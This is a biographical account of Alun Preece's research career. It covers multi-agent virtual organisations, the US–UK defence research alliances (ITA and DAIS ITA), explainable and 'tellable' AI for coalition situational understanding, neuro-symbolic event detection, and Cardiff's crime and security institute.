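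The team built a prototype that could replace a failing provider. They simulated the changes in quality and set in advance the levels that would trigger an alert. The demonstration therefore showed that the parts worked together, but it did not show how well the system would detect failures in real services. Nguyen, Thompson and colleagues (2005), in *Delivering Services by Building and Running Virtual Organisations*, add that the prototype policed each service separately, although the aim was to judge the whole package the customer had bought. The project was due to end in September 2006, according to a Southampton news item by Lewis (2006).

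Each paper has so many authors that it is hard to say exactly what Preece contributed, but the groups' other publications give some indication. Southampton researchers wrote the specialist papers on auctions and TRAVOS, and Cardiff researchers wrote those on quality ratings. Preece's publication list includes papers with Aberdeen colleagues on managing commitments through constraints and on using arguments and evidence to enforce contracts. He therefore probably worked on how agents decide what to offer and how the system settles disputes.

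### Other projects at Aberdeen

Preece also applied ontologies in industry and science. He and his colleagues worked with the oil services company Baker Hughes to build an ontology of 1,200 concepts for recording what experts knew about drilling. He took part in Advanced Knowledge Technologies (AKT), a consortium of five universities, and in Qurator, which helped scientists judge the quality of their data. He was a co-investigator on FEARLUS-G, which gave researchers shared access to simulations of land use, and on PolicyGrid, part of the National Centre for e-Social Science. By 2007, his last year at Aberdeen, he was using ontologies to match sensors to military missions in the first ITA.

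## Cardiff: defence research alliances and the crime and security institute

The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence formed the first ITA in September 2006, when Preece was still at Aberdeen. IBM's announcement, posted by Imperial College London, another member, as *International Technology Alliance formed to drive joint research for U.S. Army* (2006), lists Aberdeen but not Cardiff among the seven UK universities taking part. Preece therefore probably brought his role in the alliance with him when he moved to Cardiff.

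### The two alliances

The first alliance, formally the Network and Information Sciences ITA, studied how forces from different countries could share information over wireless and sensor networks. It had 25 partners and could run for ten years at a cost of up to $135.8 million. The Ministry of Defence, the US Army and some of the partners paid for the basic research, which covered network theory, security, information from sensors, and planning. Three researchers guided each of these areas, one from each government and one from the consortium.

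Preece was UK Academic Technical Area Lead in both the first and second alliances. Cardiff University's profile of him does not describe the role's duties, but the title suggests that he helped direct one area of research.

The second alliance, also led by IBM, was the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences ITA, or DAIS ITA. *Army lab announces new alliance with UK Ministry of Defence* (Brady, 2016) lists 13 partners besides IBM, this time including Cardiff. The results of the basic research were to be public, while separate projects would turn them into military and commercial products. "Distributed analytics" means analysing data on many devices, close to where it is collected. In Cardiff University's *Meeting of 'big data' alliance* (2016), Preece said the researchers were trying to "turn the data centre inside out", so that a disaster response team, for example, could process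 data on the spot.

The two governments offered up to $80 million over ten years, according to Cardiff University's *International alliance on distributed analytics via artificial intelligence and machine learning*, but the alliance closed in 2021 after five years. Under DAIS ITA's *Initial Program Plan*, the researchers were to understand within five years the principles of a "distributed coalition intelligence", a network of people and machines from several countries that could analyse a situation together. A working system was not due until the tenth year.

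DAIS ITA reported that it produced 494 external publications, involved about 70 research staff and funded about 36 PhD students. An annual review panel of US and UK experts praised the alliance for turning military problems into basic research that good conferences would accept. The alliance also reported that several results were moving into development programmes, but did not name them.

Preece led Cardiff's part in the DAIS ITA. With BAE Systems and IBM, the university led the building of a testbed for combining machine learning with automated reasoning, according to Cardiff University's *DAIS ITA* (2018). Other Cardiff research in the alliance was further from Preece's earlier work. For example, the university worked with Yale and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to develop a mathematical model of how social groups split.

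### Coalition situational understanding

Much of Preece's work in the DAIS ITA concerned coalition situational understanding, the shared grasp of a situation that partner organisations build from their combined data, software and people. In *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, Preece and Cerutti (2019) applied the idea to military operations that span several settings at once, such as cities, space and computer networks. They borrowed from UK military doctrine the distinction between insight, which is knowing and analysing what is happening, and foresight, which adds a judgement about what may happen next.

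Their design has four layers, and any partner can supply parts of any layer:

1. Data sources, such as cameras, microphones and people's reports, supply the raw material.
2. Learned models identify objects and activities in the data.
3. Fusion programs combine these findings into an estimate of the current situation, which provides insight.
4. Reasoning programs use the estimate to predict what may follow, which provides foresight.

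Information also travels downwards. A conclusion in an upper layer can lead the system to adjust a model or point a sensor at something else.

Preece and Cerutti illustrate this with a public marketplace under video surveillance. A neural network detects a sudden outbreak of movement that looks violent. The system looks for other evidence and finds recent sound recordings of rhythmic chanting. Together, the movement and the chanting indicate a harmless local dance. A program could recognise the dance if it had learned from enough examples. Otherwise it would refer the case to someone who knew the local culture.

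KRAFT had also combined knowledge from many sources, but its constraints were exact statements that companies had written down. A neural network may misinterpret a video, so Preece and Cerutti wanted learned models to pass on their uncertainty along with their results. These would often go to symbolic systems, which reason with explicit facts and rules, as Preece's early knowledge-based systems did.

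Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.8 that a sound was an explosion, and another gives 0.9 that a siren followed. If a rule requires both events and the two estimates are independent, its conclusion has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the models had output only the labels "explosion" and "siren", the rule would have applied as if both events were certain.

People also need to know how far to trust the result, especially when another country supplied the software and there is little time to get used to it. Preece and Cerutti proposed explanations in three layers:

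| Layer | Purpose | In the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | To show that the system "did the thing right" | The movements and sounds that most influenced the neural network |
| Justification | To show that it "did the right thing" | Why movement and chanting together suggest a dance |
| Assurance | To give confidence that it generally does the right thing | Evidence that it considered both harmless and aggressive explanations |

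The wording of the first two layers closely follows Boehm's formula for verification and validation, which Preece had used in 1998. Different people would need different layers. An engineer might want to trace a fault through the model, a commander would need to know whether the conclusion was sound, and an auditor would need to know whether the system followed policy. The assurance layer is the vaguest of the three. Its definition requires explicit references to policies or an ontology, but the marketplace example contains neither.

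The paper's other scenarios include an unmanned headquarters of "virtual staff officers". It would be closer to danger than the human staff, who would still make the key decisions. All the scenarios are illustrations, and the paper reports no experiments.

### Telling the system what it does not know

Explanations carry information from the system to its users. Preece and his colleagues used "tellability" for the reverse, where people give the system knowledge it will then use. They wanted this because the neural networks of the time needed large amounts of training data, and a unit in the field would have neither the data nor the time to retrain one. This was a reasonable view in 2019. Language models that accept instructions in ordinary words have since made it much easier to tell a system something, though not necessarily to make it use the information correctly.

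*Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (Braines, Cerutti and colleagues, 2020), which Preece co-wrote, contains the clearest example. A user connects a nightclub's camera to a neural network trained to recognise 101 general human activities. The network keeps reporting shot put and hammer throwing. The user marks both as normal for that camera, and the programs that receive the network's reports ignore those two activities from then on.

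This takes moments because the network does not change. But if the network mistook a real fight for hammer throwing, the user's correction would hide the fight. Braines and colleagues accepted that a network trained for the particular place would be better, but thought that nobody could prepare one for every place in advance.

Users could also define new events by drawing them in a program called Cogni-Sketch. To describe a bomb attack, they dragged symbols for an explosion and a siren onto a canvas, then specified which sound started the event, which ended it, and how close together the sounds had to be in time and place. The program turned the drawing into rules in ProbLog, a programming language that attaches probabilities to facts and rules. These rules were in effect a small knowledge base, which other members of the coalition could also use.

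### What the researchers built and tested

In 2020 the Cardiff team and its partners combined several of these ideas in a program called the Situational Understanding Explorer, or SUE. *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues, 2020) describes a city map that shows each sensor and the country that owns it. Coloured circles mark events, from red for a strong belief that something important is happening to blue for nothing significant. Users can click on the map or type requests to a chat program.

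In one example, the system detects a shooting in a video clip. It highlights the gunman in red, but not a person walking past, and gives the picture more weight than the sound. The highlighting shows what influenced the neural network, but the network could focus on the right person and still misclassify what he was doing. The designers also wanted SUE to display two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from the data, as when a picture is blurred, and the other comes from gaps in what the model has learned, but more training can reduce only the second kind.

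The working version connected SUE to a program that recognised activities in video and sound, and another that combined simple events into complex ones. In two demonstrations with recordings from live exercises, the team showed that the parts could work together. Barrett-Powell and colleagues give no figures for missed events or false alarms, and had not yet tested whether the explanations helped anyone make better decisions.

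Braines and colleagues had not yet run experiments with people, but they planned to give simple tasks to a large group recruited online and to run a more open-ended exercise with specialists such as intelligence analysts. Preece had worked on similar experiments before. Cardiff University's list of his publications includes two 2017 papers on conversational programs. One reports an experimental evaluation of a program called SHERLOCK, and the other examines users who confirmed information that a program had misread. Such misreadings matter for tellability, because a system can misunderstand what a person tells it.

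The team's early version of the part that combined events relied on neural networks already trained to recognise the simple events, but *A Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Complex Event Processing* (2020) explains that suitable networks were not always available. The team therefore adopted DeepProbLog, which makes a neural network's outputs part of a ProbLog program's knowledge base. Developers write the rules and label only the times when a complex event occurs. When the rules give the wrong answer during training, the system uses the error to adjust the network, which gradually learns to recognise simple events that nobody has labelled.

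Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues (2021) showed in *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* that this method could detect complex events in sound and could still learn when a moderate share of the labels were wrong. The same team's 2023 paper on DeepProbCEP extended the approach to adversarial settings, where an opponent may try to mislead the system. In another 2023 paper, Preece and four co-authors addressed how a partner can check the origin of shared data or models. They used verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements whose source the recipient can confirm.

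Preece later helped run experiments on a related question, whether people make better decisions when they can see and change a model's reasoning. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) used "concept bottleneck" models, which first estimate features that people can understand, such as whether a skin lesion is scaly, and then base their final answer on those estimates. A user who disagrees with an estimate can change it with a slider and see whether the answer changes.

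In one study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with a model's help. In the other, 104 people each played 14 games of blackjack with advice from a model. Some participants had an accurate model and others had a deliberately weaker one. Some saw only the model's advice, while others also saw the concepts or could change them.

Explanations brought people's choices closer to the models', but did not significantly improve accuracy. Accuracy was about the same whether people could change the concepts or only see them, and the trust people gained from making changes was sometimes misplaced. Only 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had sliders for changing the concepts used them, as did seven of the 12 doctors. The medical study was small and had no comparison group without explanations.

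These results give reason to doubt the assumptions behind the earlier designs, that explainability would raise people's confidence and tellability would improve the machine's performance. They do not settle the matter, because moving a slider corrects one answer, whereas the person in the marketplace would supply local knowledge that the system lacked.

### The crime and security institute

Cardiff University launched the Crime and Security Research Institute on 29 September 2015. It was one of five new institutes, according to the university's *Vice-Chancellor sets sights on five major world issues* (2015), and joined four that had opened in 2011. The university's *Research Institute Focus* (2017) names three founding groups: the Universities' Police Science Institute, the Violence Research Group, and the Data and Knowledge Engineering group in computer science. Preece was a co-director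 by December 2016, when the DAIS ITA held its first meeting in Cardiff.

The DAIS programme then became the institute's computer science unit. EUCTER, an academic network on counter-terrorism in the European Union, lists it alongside the police and violence groups and a newer unit that studied social media and disinformation. The DAIS group continued after the alliance it was named after had ended. Cardiff University's *Distributed Analytics and Information Science Group* names Preece as the group's leader and describes work on AI that can adapt quickly, estimate its own uncertainty and run close to the front line.

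The institute was later renamed the Security, Crime and Intelligence Innovation Institute. The university presented it alongside four other institutes at the Royal Institution in London on 9 March 2023, and it had its own launch in Cardiff on 20 April, according to Cardiff University's *Security, Crime, and Intelligence Innovation Institute officially launched* (2023). By then its themes were policing, violence, defence and "information threats".

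Cardiff University invested £5.4 million of its own research funding in five institutes, including the crime and security institute (Cardiff University, 2023). The others work on digital transformation, net zero, neuroscience and mental health, and the immune system. The announcement does not give each institute's share. Several of the university's articles about the crime and security institute mention the £5.4 million, including *Experts gather at Cardiff's inaugural security, crime, and intelligence conference* (2023), but the money did not pay for the conference.

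Cardiff University's *Senior management* lists five co-directors:

- Martin Innes, the lead co-director
- Simon Moore, a professor of public health research who directs the Violence Research Group
- Alun Preece, who is also deputy head of the School of Computer Science and Informatics
- Amanda Robinson, a criminologist who directs the Universities' Police Science Institute
- Kate Daunt, a professor of marketing

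### Preece's work and his colleagues'

The institute's best-known achievement is the Cardiff Model for preventing violence, which Jonathan Shepherd, an earlier co-director, and the Violence Research Group developed. Receptionists in emergency departments ask injured people where the attack happened and what weapon the attacker used. The hospital removes the names and shares the information with the police and local authorities, who can then focus on the places where violence occurs. The university credits the model with reducing violence and says several other countries are copying it.

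Preece's work overlapped most with the research on social media. Innes led a centre that studied how the police could use online information, and its researchers used a program called Sentinel to follow rumours and false news. Preece was the first author of a 2018 paper on Sentinel, written with Innes and five others. He also co-wrote papers on COVID-19 misinformation and on reports of disinformation on Twitter. Cardiff University says in *About us* that the institute uncovered attempts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake social media accounts, to stir up division after the 2017 terrorist attacks in the UK. The university names no individual researchers in this account.

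The university's main claim of commercial impact for Preece's own group concerns blockchain, a shared record that no one partner can easily alter in secret. It says that the group's research enabled the formation of SIMBA Chain, a company that has won contracts worth more than £9.11 million and built secure messaging and data systems for the US Navy, the US Air Force and the Department of Defense. In 2017, Preece and three co-authors published a paper on using blockchain to manage equipment that coalition partners share. But the university does not say what he personally contributed to SIMBA Chain, or how much of the company's later business depended on the research.
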